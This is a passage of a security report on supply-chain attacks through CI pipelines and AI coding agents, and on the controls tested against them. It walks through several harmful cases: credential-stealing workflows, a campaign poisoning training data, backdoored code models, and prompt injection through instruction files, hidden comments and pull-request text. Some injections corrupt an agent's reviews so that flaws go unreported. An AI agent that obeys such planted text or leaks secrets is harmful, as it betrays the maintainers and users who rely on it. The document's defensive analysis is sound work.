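GhostAction, a large campaign that used no AI agents, is a useful comparison for these incidents. It came to light in September 2025, when the attackers affected 817 repositories and stole 3,325 secrets. The campaign returned a year later, and The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports that the attackers reached 772 public repositories between 31 August and 30 September 2026. From 7 to 9 October, more than 500 GitHub accounts added a malicious workflow to tens of thousands of repositories.

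An attacker obtains a developer's GitHub token, most likely from a collection of credentials stolen by other malware, and reads the developer's workflow files to learn the names of the secrets those files use. The attacker then adds a new workflow under the developer's name, disguised as a security audit. This workflow sends the named secrets to an outside server and searches the project's whole history for keys, including any that were later deleted.

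An attacker used the account of Henry Wu, a well-known developer, to reach 318 repositories in 16 minutes. A valid token was enough, so the attack didn't depend on a model misreading an instruction or a stranger's issue getting past anyone's settings.

Tokens stolen in one attack often make the next one possible. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), attackers took credentials from TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries, on 11 May. A week later they used those credentials to publish a malicious version of Nx Console, a Visual Studio Code extension, through which they breached GitHub. The Trivy and LiteLLM attacks in March appear to have followed the same pattern.

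GhostAction is far larger than any known attack through an AI agent, which suggests that criminals don't yet need agents to get into pipelines. But its workflow also searches for Anthropic, OpenAI and OpenRouter keys, so wider use of AI gives such attackers more to steal.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, openly tries to damage AI models by corrupting their training data. It supplies links and asks website owners to hide them in their pages. AI companies' web crawlers that follow the links collect code with logic errors and other bugs. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* describes the errors as subtle, which would make them harder to filter out than obvious errors.

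The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Futurism, a member told the technology site The Register that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies. That claim appears to come from one anonymous source.

Poison Fountain is a real attempt at training-data poisoning, but neither Futurism nor SC Media reports a measured effect on any model. Futurism notes that it is unclear how many websites will take part and whether AI companies can easily remove the material.

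SC Media writes that Poison Fountain drew inspiration from research in which a small amount of malicious data significantly impaired a model. If this refers to the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment, the comparison is misleading, because those documents planted a backdoor, whereas Poison Fountain aims to make models worse at code in general. Halder and colleagues found that such general damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data.

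Poison Fountain promises a practically endless supply of bad code, so it may be able to produce enough for a large training set. But crawlers would have to collect the code, and developers' filters would have to let it through. A filter could discard everything from a known Poison Fountain address without examining the code.

A researcher could measure the effect by collecting the material as a crawler would, then training two small models on the same data, except that only one also gets the material. That would show whether the bugs are harmful in a given amount. Only the AI companies could find out how much of the material has reached their training sets.

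### What the reports miss and exaggerate

Each of these incidents has a number attached to it, but the numbers count different things.

| Incident | Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | 2,349 | Credentials stolen, from 1,079 machines |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 4,000 | Downloads of the altered package |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 | Downloads of the malicious package |
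| GhostAction, October 2026 | Tens of thousands | Repositories that received the workflow |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | At most 50 | Messages that reached the attacker's collection address |

Only the Nx figure counts stolen credentials. A download count can be much higher than the number of victims, because a pipeline may download the same package on every run and automated services copy new packages without running them. A download count can also understate the harm, since one infected runner may hold dozens of secrets, as the Shai-Hulud 2 data showed.

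Writers often overstate such figures. grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* treats Cline's 4,000 downloads as 4,000 compromised machines and the issue title as the established cause. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) likewise states that the attacker exploited the flaw Khan had published, which Khan only presumes. Both companies sell security products, and an attack through an AI bot makes a better story than an unrevoked token. The Cline attack probably required both. If Cline had deleted the right npm token on 9 February, the attacker's release eight days later would have failed, however the attacker had obtained the token.

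The label "AI incident" is also too broad. The March attack on LiteLLM and the November attack on agent-framework were thefts through compromised packages, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the packages' AI functions played a part. Counting these attacks as AI incidents is reasonable when assessing which AI products are at risk, but misleading when measuring how often AI agents let attackers in. The Cline release is the only incident here that counts as an agent letting an attacker in, and its first step is an inference.

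Other events are never counted. Security companies watch public package indexes closely, so a malicious release has a good chance of being noticed within hours. An Upwind researcher found the malicious LiteLLM package before LiteLLM did. Far fewer people watch what happens inside someone else's pipeline. Khan noticed the suspicious failures in Cline's nightly workflow because he already knew about the project's flaw and kept checking it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, dates the Cline incident to 17 February, although the first signs of an intruder appeared 17 days earlier.

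Attackers also remove evidence. The LiteLLM attacker deleted workflow records on 10 October and again on 21 October, minutes after publishing the package. A small project without a security team might never have reconstructed what happened. Downstream victims have little reason to report a compromise, which may be why no organisation had come forward after 49,000 downloads. A company whose own agent disclosed a password has even less reason to report it, since the company can replace the password without telling anyone.

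Corrupted reviews, like the one in the GitInject tests, are probably the hardest incidents to count. A maintainer who merged a change after such a review would have no stolen token to trace or strange package to remove. If someone later found the flaw, it would look like an ordinary mistake the reviewer had missed.

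## Tests of controls

After the unauthorised release in February, Cline removed its AI workflows. Attackers could no longer steer the agent through hostile issues, but Cline also lost the agent's help. Most teams want a control that stops attacks and leaves the agent useful. Researchers have tested controls for training data, pipelines and secrets, but few tested them against an attacker who knew about the control and tried to work around it.

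### Filtering poisoned examples out of training data

A developer who collects code from the web could try to remove poisoned examples before training on it. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested several detectors on poison that has no trigger. Each example paired a plain-English description of a short Python task with code that carries it out. To poison an example, Improta kept the description and replaced the secure code with insecure code that did the same job. Improta then trained three small models (CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5) on 1,200 examples, with between 0% and 20% of them poisoned.

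Two of the detectors, spectral signatures and activation clustering, use a trained model's internal numerical representations of the examples. Spectral signatures finds the directions in which these representations vary most and flags the examples that lie furthest along them. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups to try to separate the poisoned ones from the rest. Semgrep, an ordinary code scanner, searches the code for known insecure patterns without using the model.

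Improta scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that were flagged). A perfect detector scores 1. Even when 20% of the data was poisoned, spectral signatures scored at most 0.34 and activation clustering at most 0.40. One version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples when the data was entirely clean. Semgrep did best, scoring 0.40 with 5% of the data poisoned and 0.70 with 20%. The table gives Semgrep's results as counts.

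| Poisoned examples among 1,200 | Caught | Missed | Clean examples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 80 |
| 120 | 73 | 47 | 62 |
| 240 | 149 | 91 | 38 |

Semgrep's score rises mainly because there are more poisoned examples to find. It caught about 60% of them at every poisoning level, but as their number grew, a larger share of its alarms were correct. Improta points out that real attacks can succeed with less than 3% of the data poisoned. False alarms would then be a much bigger problem. At the error rates from the 5% test, a hypothetical set of a million examples with 1,000 poisoned would produce about 580 correct alarms and 70,000 false ones.

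A developer with plenty of code could accept losing about 7% of the clean data and discard everything Semgrep flagged. But about 42% of the poisoned examples would remain, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. An attacker who needed 250 examples to get through such a filter would have to plant only about 600.

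Poisoned examples without a trigger are hard to separate from clean code because they have little in common with each other. A shared trigger can make a model's internal representations of poisoned examples differ from those of clean ones. Without a trigger, each poisoned example is a normal request followed by working code, perhaps with a single unsafe setting. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) adds that a pattern may be suspicious in one program and legitimate in another. For example, switching off a certificate check is dangerous in a banking app but fairly normal in a test on a programmer's own computer.

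A trigger doesn't always make detection easier, either. Tran and colleagues found that prompts with and without their formatting trigger looked nearly the same inside the poisoned model, which may be why retraining did so little to remove the backdoor.

Improta used small models and a small dataset, so the scores may not apply to current commercial models. CodeT5+ and AST-T5 wrote better code than CodeBERT and generally gave better detection results, so a stronger model might separate poisoned samples from clean ones more clearly.

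### Finding poison after training

Detection works much better when the developer already has an example of the harm. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeTracer, which looks for the training files that caused a bad suggestion reported by a user. A language model first describes the flaw. A search program then picks the 500 training files whose code is most similar, and the language model checks each one for the same flaw.

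The researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones, or 140 for an attack that needs several versions of each file. Across eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it found, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. A trace took less than a minute and cost about $0.33. In one test CodeTracer also flagged 40 clean files, about twice the number of poisoned ones, but a developer would lose little by removing 40 files out of 80,000.

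CodeTracer can't help until somebody notices the bad suggestion, and a well-made backdoor produces code that looks normal. It also needs the training data, and Gao and colleagues assume that the poison entered during fine-tuning, not pretraining. They acknowledge that an attacker could send in false reports, which might cause the developer to delete good code, and suggest that a person review the reports.

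*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, a scanner for people who download a finished model and so don't have its training data. CodeScan relies on a side effect of poisoning, which is that a poisoned model given the first token of the planted code tends to produce the rest, even without the trigger.

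CodeScan takes 20 harmless, unfinished programs, adds the same token to the end of each and has the model being tested continue them. It repeats this with other tokens from a large vocabulary. Most tokens lead to 20 different continuations. When many of the continuations share the same structure, a second language model checks whether that structure contains the kind of flaw the defender is looking for. This check matters because clean models also repeat themselves. Given the word "month", for instance, a clean model may list the months every time.

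The main test of CodeScan used 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones, each with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan flagged all the poisoned models and recovered the right planted code in 81 of them. It wrongly flagged two clean models, whereas BAIT, an earlier scanner designed for ordinary language, wrongly flagged 19. CodeScan took just under an hour per scan on average.

The defender has to decide in advance which flaws to look for, so a backdoor that produces some other flaw would go undetected. CodeScan also depends on the planted code having a recognisable structure. The models in *Poison with Style* write a different flawed function for each task, so there may be no single structure to find. Yan and colleagues didn't test that attack.

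### Controls on the pipeline

Isbarov and colleagues used GitInject to test several controls that an owner can add to a workflow. They tested each control with nine attacks that arrive through a pull request, and with five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting missing tests and checking whether the documentation still matches the code. They ran each attack and task five times per control.

| Control | Attacks still succeeding, of 9 | Ordinary tasks still working, of 5 |
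|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Not leaving the repository token on disk | 6 | 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing instruction files from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| Token, tool and file controls together | 2 | 4 |
| Accepting only trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four of these controls | 0 | 3 |
| Letting the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line in the workflow file and did not cause any ordinary tasks to fail. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every project that uses the standard checkout step, with or without an AI agent. It protects only that token, so the Gemini key was still exposed in the memory of a running program.

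Restricting the agent's tools protected the Gemini key as well, because the agent could no longer run the commands that retrieved it. One ordinary task stopped working because it also needed such commands.

Removing Markdown files from the checkout deletes CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md, so all six attacks that used those files failed. The other three used the pull request's own text. The token, tool and file controls together stopped all but two attacks, one that talks the reviewer out of reporting a flaw and one that runs up the owner's bill.

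This filter may not remain effective, because removing Markdown files leaves newer kinds of configuration in place, such as Google's custom commands in TOML files and Anthropic's custom tools in Python or TypeScript. An owner who lists the dangerous files would have to update the list with each release of the agent.

Accepting only trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because they came from strangers, so the agent never started. A project that installed the agent to review strangers' contributions could no longer use it for that, and a score of four tasks out of five understates this loss. The control also wouldn't affect a malicious instruction file that somebody had merged earlier.

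The table is useful for comparing controls, but the researchers chose the attacks by hand, so two successes out of nine doesn't mean that a real attacker has a 22% chance of succeeding. The test included only five ordinary tasks, so it is also unclear how much the controls would interfere with work on a real project.

### Corrupted reviews and human approval

Four of the nine attacks corrupt the agent's review, and all four still worked under the restriction on tools. An owner can prevent token theft by forbidding the command or file read it requires. But an agent can overlook a flaw just by leaving it out of its review, and the owner can't block the agent from writing reviews because that is its job.

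Removing instruction files stopped the three of these four attacks that relied on them. The fourth was in the pull request's description, which the reviewer normally needs to read.

All four attacks still succeeded when the agent could not merge changes. This restriction does prevent the worst immediate result, the agent merging malicious code by itself. But maintainers still receive a review that doesn't mention the flaw, and they may merge the change because of that review. Some of the benefit therefore depends on how carefully they read the code themselves, which Isbarov and colleagues did not measure.

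Owners can also have GitHub hold each run from an outsider until a maintainer approves it. If the maintainer refuses, every attack in the table fails, including the one that runs up the owner's bill, because the agent never starts. But contributors have to wait, and a maintainer has to look at every contribution first, which is the work the agent was supposed to save. Isbarov and colleagues left approval out of the table because it turns automatic review into a different service.

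Approval stops an attack only if the maintainer notices it. A new CLAUDE.md file would appear in the list of changed files, so a maintainer who knew about the attack could spot it in seconds. Instructions in a hidden HTML comment would be harder to find, but the workflow could remove such comments automatically, as Nakibly and Babo did in their replay of real attacks.

### Warnings in the prompt

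The easiest control is to warn the agent. *CARI* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that repair failing software tests, in which the malicious request was in the output the agents had to read. One version of the prompt gave a general warning that such output might contain unsafe instructions. The other set a strict policy against specific behaviours, including reading secrets, sending data out and tampering with tests.

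The researchers paired each malicious request with a harmless one that arrived the same way and required a similar action for a legitimate purpose. This meant an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

| Prompt | Model | Malicious requests that succeeded | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
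| Strict policy | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| Strict policy | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning barely protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. The strict policy stopped most attacks on both models, but GPT-5.4-mini failed to complete nearly four fifths of the harmless requests with that policy in place.

Some owners might accept some of those failures, because the harmless requests also came from test output and they may not want an agent to take any instructions from it. But an agent that repairs tests has to act on error messages, and a helpful message about a missing component can look much like an attack. The policy would probably interfere less with an agent that only labels issues, since that job rarely requires any of the forbidden actions.

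### Keeping keys away from the model

Brokered credentials let an agent use a key without seeing it. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. The agent sends its request, without a key, to a program running beside it. That program adds the key, forwards the request to the outside service and returns the answer. It can also limit the number, size and destination of the agent's requests. Someone who hijacks the agent can misuse this program while they control the agent, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

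Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested one such product, Corvic Security Vault. They work for Corvic, which makes it. On 27 September 2026 they ran test code in the product's sandbox, the closed environment where an agent's code runs. The code could use a connection to GitHub in one experiment and to FRED, a service that supplies economic data, in the other.

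The code looked for the keys in its environment variables, in 12 places where programs often store credentials, and in the requests it prepared. It also contacted public services that send back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault had attached a key to requests for the wrong site. The researchers wrote down beforehand the result they expected from each check.

All 16 checks gave the expected results. The code logged in to GitHub although it never held a key, and the echo services received no key. When the code contacted OpenAI, for which no connection had been set up, OpenAI's server replied that the login was missing, so the vault had not sent the GitHub key to OpenAI.

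The connection to FRED failed because the vault put the key in the request's header, while FRED requires it in the web address. Nothing leaked, and Kenney and colleagues counted this as a fault in the connection's settings, separate from the 16 security checks. But the failure makes the other FRED results less informative. If no login ever worked, the absence of a key from the echo services could mean that the vault wasn't attaching it correctly anywhere. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because its login worked.

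A bigger gap is that the tests included no attacks. The researchers ran their own harmless code and didn't test an agent that had received injected instructions. They also didn't test hostile destinations or redirects, in which a trusted site passes a request to another server and might send the key with it. They say the most valuable next step is to run a standard injection test on an agent that uses the vault.

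*CredLeakBench* (2026) offers nearly 1,800 scenarios that might be used to test controls. It uses fake secrets and checks a record of network traffic to determine whether any have leaked, so an agent's mistaken account of its own behaviour can't affect the result. However, it runs in a simulator, and the GitInject comparison found that simulators can miss attacks that depend on a real runner.

Even a perfect broker doesn't reduce what the agent is allowed to do. If the date library's reviewer had a brokered token that could change code, a stranger could still write text that persuaded it to do so. Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats before and after adding the vault, on a scale up to 25. The rating for sending a key to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, but that for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements,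 but the difference makes sense. A broker would probably stop the token thefts in the GitInject tests, while the corrupted reviews would continue because they don't use a key.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes a broker that grants the agent narrowly defined actions, which could reduce this remaining risk. The paper describes a prototype and a plan for evaluating it.

### Hardware-bound credentials

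A broker's key still works for anyone who steals it from the broker. In November 2026 Ganesan proposed the Agent Authenticator, which would adapt passkeys, the hardware-protected logins that many websites offer to people. The agent's computer would have a separate private key for each service. A security chip would store the keys and sign requests without ever releasing them, so a thief could not copy them to another machine.

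The software that runs the agent, not the model, would report to the authenticator which site it has connected to, so injected text could not trick the agent into logging in to an attacker's server. The owner would sign a statement of what the agent may do and for how long. Risky actions, such as publishing a package, would also need the owner's approval on a phone or other device.

Nobody has tested this design. Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. He lists five past attacks and predicts that the design would have blocked three of them, including Comment and Control and the Nx theft, and contained the other two. These predictions are based on the incident reports and the design, so they can't be compared with results such as GitInject's.

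Ganesan acknowledges several weaknesses. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program requested a signature from the chip, so malware with administrator rights could get around the check. People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them. An agent with a valid key and statement could still misuse the permissions its owner gave it.

Adoption may be slow as well. Ganesan cites an Astrix Security analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, in which 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth, an established system for granting limited access. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that agent software has no standard practice for handling secrets.

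### Scanning for secrets before publication

Secret scanners can catch a leak before it becomes public, so the owner doesn't have to replace the key. People often leak keys in bug reports by pasting a log or a settings file. *IssueGuard* (Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that checks a report as its author writes it. It uses 761 text patterns to find possible secrets. A small language model then checks the surrounding text to rule out harmless strings, such as a placeholder in an example.

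The researchers compared its precision (the share of warnings that were right) and recall (the share of real secrets it found) with those of two widely used scanners.

| Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| IssueGuard | 92.5% | 92.9% |
| TruffleHog | 55.4% | 93.9% |
| Gitleaks | 49.1% | 90.2% |

Reading the context removed most of the false alarms and led to few additional missed secrets. But the advantage may be smaller in practice. When the researchers tried the model on 178 public repositories, its recall for secrets fell to 87% and its precision to 51%, meaning about half of its warnings were wrong. They don't report how the other scanners performed on those repositories.

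Recall may also be lower than either test suggests. The researchers built their test set with the same 761 patterns that IssueGuard uses, so it contains no secrets that those patterns would miss.

Fifty people in software jobs also submitted ten issues each, five with the extension and five without. Although they were told to look for secrets, 66% of them overlooked some when checking by hand, and IssueGuard flagged those cases. This is good evidence that people miss secrets even when they are looking. It is weaker evidence of how people would respond to the warnings in daily work, where about half the warnings might be false and nobody has told people to be careful.

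IssueGuard also works from the command line, which agents use to post on GitHub, but Rahman and colleagues tested it only with people. It might stop an agent from accidentally pasting a password into a comment. Deliberate theft is harder to catch because the attacker can tell the agent to disguise the secret. Guan got stolen credentials past GitHub's scanner by encoding them, and Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that IssueGuard's patterns may also miss heavily disguised secrets.

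### Attackers who adapt

Anyone can usually read a public project's workflow file, so an attacker can often see which controls the owner has added and plan around them. RyotaK, for example, bypassed several of Anthropic's fixes to its action.

Tools for detecting poisoned data have had the most testing of this kind. Gao and colleagues tried to hide malicious functions from CodeTracer's search by padding them with irrelevant code, and they added comments to mislead the model that judges each file. CodeTracer still found most of the poisoned files.

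Yan and colleagues varied the amount of poison to see whether a small dose could produce a working backdoor that CodeScan would miss, and found none that did. When they planted three versions of the flawed code in one model, CodeScan missed one. The model rarely produced that version even when the trigger was present, so the attacker would have gained little. In both tests, the people who built the defence also designed the attacks, and an outsider might think of one they didn't.

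The GitInject countermeasure tests reused the original attacks. An attacker facing the token, tool and file controls could try a type of instruction file that the filter ignores, or refine the wording of the pull request, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did with great success.

Isbarov and colleagues have already built a tool, GitInject, that could test this. It can have a language model rewrite a failed attack and try again, and for some workflows it can do this without starting a real runner, in under five seconds per attempt. The researchers could run it against each control in the countermeasure table and report how many attempts it takes to break each one.

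Brokered credentials need a similar test on a live pipeline, with an agent that has received injected instructions and a broker that gives it real permissions. The test should count unwanted actions as well as stolen keys, since an attacker who can't steal the key will try to use it through the agent.

Human approval is also untested against someone trying to get past it. Researchers could get consent from volunteer maintainers, plant instruction files in some of the pull requests those maintainers handle in a normal week, and count how many of the resulting runs they approve.

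## Official guidance compared with the test results

Standards groups, government agencies and GitHub publish advice for teams that develop software with AI. This advice summarizes what experts have learned from incidents and older software, so it is a different kind of evidence from test results. It covers some risks that nobody has tested, but some of the advice on poisoned training data does not reflect more recent experiments.

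### The main documents

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free security guides. *Development-time threats*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange, covers how people build models and agents. This section uses the text of 2 December 2026. In December 2025, OWASP (2025) released a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications. Hundreds of experts shaped the list and wrote its entries in response to real incidents. The first entry, agent goal hijack, includes prompt injection. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* is the closest thing to a checklist for a project like the date library, but it has only a short passage on AI assistants.

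Two government documents are mainly about data and models, and neither covers an AI agent that reads a stranger's pull request. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published SP 800-218A in July 2024 as an AI supplement to its guide to secure software development. The supplement covers building models and adding them to software, but not running them afterwards. In May 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies advised organisations to track where their AI data comes from, digitally sign it, encrypt it and limit who can change it.

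GitHub's advice is more specific. *Under the hood* (2026) warns that everything in an action shares one trust domain by default, so a rogue agent can reach the secrets there. GitHub built its Agentic Workflows tool to separate these parts. *Security Architecture* explains the design. The details below come from a May 2026 copy, which predates the tool's general release.

### Where training data and models come from

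The guidance documents on training agree that developers should record the origin of their data and models and check that nobody has altered them. OWASP recommends storing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. This matters for datasets that list web addresses instead of holding the content, because whoever later controls an address can replace what is there. But a hash can't reveal poison that was already present when it was calculated, so the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment would have passed this check.

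Records are more useful after somebody has found a problem. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* warns that malicious users can give positive feedback to wrong answers, and recommends recording where feedback came from so that a company can trace the damage. OWASP acknowledges that an inventory of AI components doesn't block anything until an organisation builds a check that uses it.

OWASP's advice on removing poison fits the evidence less well. OWASP suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples. That may help against poison that worsens a model's overall performance, but it made little difference to the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested.

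OWASP's list of detection methods includes spectral signatures and activation clustering, both of which scored poorly in Improta's tests on insecure code. The code scanner that did better isn't on the list. OWASP does warn that careful attackers can make poisoned examples resemble normal data.

It also recommends retraining a suspect model on clean data. The speed figure for one method it describes, selective amnesia, comes from MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, so it is weak evidence about a large coding model. The retraining defences that Tran and colleagues tried mostly failed.

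The date library's two maintainers don't train a model, so they control little of this. They can choose a provider and record the model version their workflow uses. The version matters because, as OWASP points out, providers may change a model without notice, and models differed greatly in their resistance to the GitInject attacks.

### Who may start an agent

OWASP advises owners to require approval for runs from all external contributors. GitHub also offers a weaker setting that covers only first-time contributors, but an attacker can get past it by contributing a harmless typo fix first.

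As OWASP describes it, the approval setting applies to pull requests from forks. It would protect the date library's reviewer, but not the labeller, which starts when someone opens an issue. Workflows that start from comments can also bypass approval. Elastic's *Security considerations*, which covers the company's own AI workflows, requires a check of the author's relationship to the project before an issue or comment can start a run. The date library could add the same check, but its labeller would then not run on issues from most of the people who report bugs. Such checks can also fail, as Wiz showed by finding ways around some optional settings that allowed any outsider to start an agent.

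The default block on `pull_request_target` is also limited, because owners can exempt individual workflow files. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, adds that many of GitHub's new protections are optional for existing organisations. For example, when GitHub made the default repository token read-only in February 2023, the change applied only to new organisations and repositories. If the date library is older than that, its token may still have write access by default.

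*GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub has also begun to separate permission to change code from permission to run workflows. This could help against campaigns like GhostAction, in which attackers needed only a stolen token to add a workflow and run it.

GitHub says that the person who starts one of its hosted agents should be able to see everything that guides it. This is good advice for a Copilot task that a maintainer assigns, and Guan's hidden comment shows the risk when the maintainer can't. It doesn't help with an automatic labeller, because a stranger starts the run, not the maintainer.

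### What the agent may touch

The agentic list recommends "least agency", which Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* summarises as giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, limited task. OpenAI's repaired issue labeller is a good example, since it can't run commands.

GitHub's Agentic Workflows put a similar idea into practice in three stages:

1. The agent runs with read-only permissions behind a firewall and saves its proposed comments or changes in a file.
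2. A separate job asks a second AI agent to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy in that file.
3. If the second agent approves, other jobs with narrow write permissions carry out the proposals.

GitHub argues that even a fully compromised agent therefore can't change the repository directly. That is sound as an argument about permissions, but a corrupted review would still get through, because it is an ordinary comment with no secret or malicious code for the second agent to find. The second agent also reads material that an attacker may have influenced. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 142 studies and concluded that most proposed defences rely on a model's judgement in this way.

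Read access can also cause harm. Levi's *GitLost* describes how an issue in a public repository could make one of these workflows leak data from the same organisation's private repositories. Aident's *How to Secure GitHub Agentic Workflows Against Prompt Injection* says that the setting for which repositories an agent may read defaults to "all" if the owner omits it. The date library should set it to the current repository only, particularly if a maintainer has supplied a personal token that also gives access to private projects.

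In public repositories, GitHub's tool also has a default filter that hides content from the AI if its author isn't an owner, member or collaborator. An AI reviewer for strangers' pull requests couldn't see the code it was meant to review, so the maintainers would have to relax the filter or approve each contribution with a label.

OWASP and GitHub disagree about how much access a workflow should have after someone applies such a label. OWASP accepts a run with secrets and a write token, because only people with write permission can apply the label, but it requires the workflow to fetch the exact version of the code that the maintainer saw. GitHub's design keeps the agent read-only in any case. GitHub's approach is safer for an AI reviewer, because a maintainer who approves the code may have missed an instruction to the agent, and pinning the code version doesn't stop a stranger from editing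 the pull request's description afterwards.

OWASP also tells developers to keep credentials in a secret manager instead of configuration that the agent can read. This is better than telling the agent not to reveal secrets. Wiz found that pipelines create some credential files during a run and that models don't recognise them as sensitive.

### How quickly a leaked secret is revoked

The guidance is weakest on how quickly teams should revoke leaked keys. OWASP advises teams to rotate secrets (replace them regularly), but doesn't say how often or set a deadline for revoking a leaked key. The AI Exchange asks teams to set deadlines for fixing vulnerable components based on severity, but doesn't ask them to do the same for leaked keys.

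Failure to revoke credentials, or slowness in doing so, has contributed to several attacks. Houwing writes that the intruders in the Ultralytics attack published two of the four malicious releases with a PyPI token that nobody had revoked. Cline deleted the wrong token, and LiteLLM overlooked its master key.

Replacing keys on a schedule would have helped in only some of these cases. The attacker used LiteLLM's key 136 days after it leaked, so a 90-day schedule would have prevented this. The attacker used Cline's token eight days after the failed revocation, which a 90-day schedule would probably not have prevented. OWASP recommends reading Cline's post-mortem but leaves out the most useful habit Cline adopted, which is to test that a revoked credential no longer works.

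Even a deadline of a few days may be too long, because the attacker behind LiteLLM's October release was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours.

OWASP's better advice is to avoid permanent credentials where possible. The date library could publish to PyPI with a temporary credential that its release workflow requests for each run. Its key for the AI provider will probably remain permanent, so the maintainers need to know in advance who will revoke it and how.

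### The settings for the date library

The table applies the advice to the date library. Its counts of attacks out of nine come from the GitInject tests of controls.

| Setting | Advised by | Route it closes | Evidence for its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every run from an outsider's pull request | OWASP | Hostile pull requests that start the reviewer | Not tested with real maintainers |
| Run agents only for trusted authors | Elastic | Hostile issues and comments | Measured for pull requests: stopped all nine attacks, but strangers get no review |
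| Don't save the repository token on disk | OWASP | Theft of that token | Measured: successful attacks fell from nine to six |
| Give the agent only the tools it needs | OWASP | Theft through commands | Measured: fell from nine to five |
| Use only approved versions of instruction files | OWASP | Configuration-file injection | Argued from principle; deleting the files cut successes from nine to three |
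| Remove hidden comments before the agent reads a post | GitHub | Hidden prompt injection | Measured: stopped all eight successful attacks in a replay of hidden ones |
| Keep the agent read-only and post through another job | GitHub | Direct changes to the project | Argued from principle; merely forbidding merges stopped none of the nine |
| Limit outside connections | GitHub | Sending secrets to an attacker's server | Argued from principle; Guan bypassed a similar firewall through GitHub itself |
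| Remove known secrets from the agent's output | GitHub | Accidental leaks | Not tested |
| Use no cache in the release workflow | OWASP | Cache poisoning | Argued from principle and past attacks |
| Publish with temporary credentials | OWASP | Later use of a stolen publishing token | Argued from principle |
| Replace permanent keys regularly | OWASP | Use of a key that leaked long ago | Not tested |

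Two volunteers could make most of these changes in an afternoon. Approving outside runs is the main ongoing work, and the value of this setting depends most on the volunteers' attention.

### Gaps and disagreements

The most serious gap in the guidance concerns instruction files in unmerged pull requests. Attacks using these files worked against seven of the nine models in the GitInject tests. OWASP's AI Exchange comes closest to addressing them, recommending that developers restrict who can change agent configuration files and compare the files with approved versions while the agent runs. For the date library, this would mean loading AGENTS.md from the main branch until a maintainer merges a new version, but OWASP doesn't apply the rule to pull requests. OWASP's cheat sheet doesn't mention instruction files where it discusses AI assistants.

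GitHub's architecture document doesn't mention them either. Its filter for outsiders' content checks only what the agent requests through a gateway, so it doesn't check the files that the checkout step writes directly to disk. Anthropic's action goes further than the written guidance by replacing a pull request's top-level CLAUDE.md.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent never receives text from hidden HTML comments. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, as described in May, instead replaces a comment's angle brackets with parentheses and passes the text on. This disables the HTML, but the agent can still read the instruction. Nakibly and Babo tested removing comments, so their result doesn't show that replacing the brackets works.

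OWASP says always to pin an action to an exact version, while Elastic says only to consider it for production. OWASP combines pinning with automatic updates that wait a few days after each release. The wait would have protected a project from the malicious Cline and LiteLLM releases, which were gone within hours. It would also delay security fixes, and maintainers can't make an exception for an urgent fix if the vendor publishes no advisory, as happened with Comment and Control.

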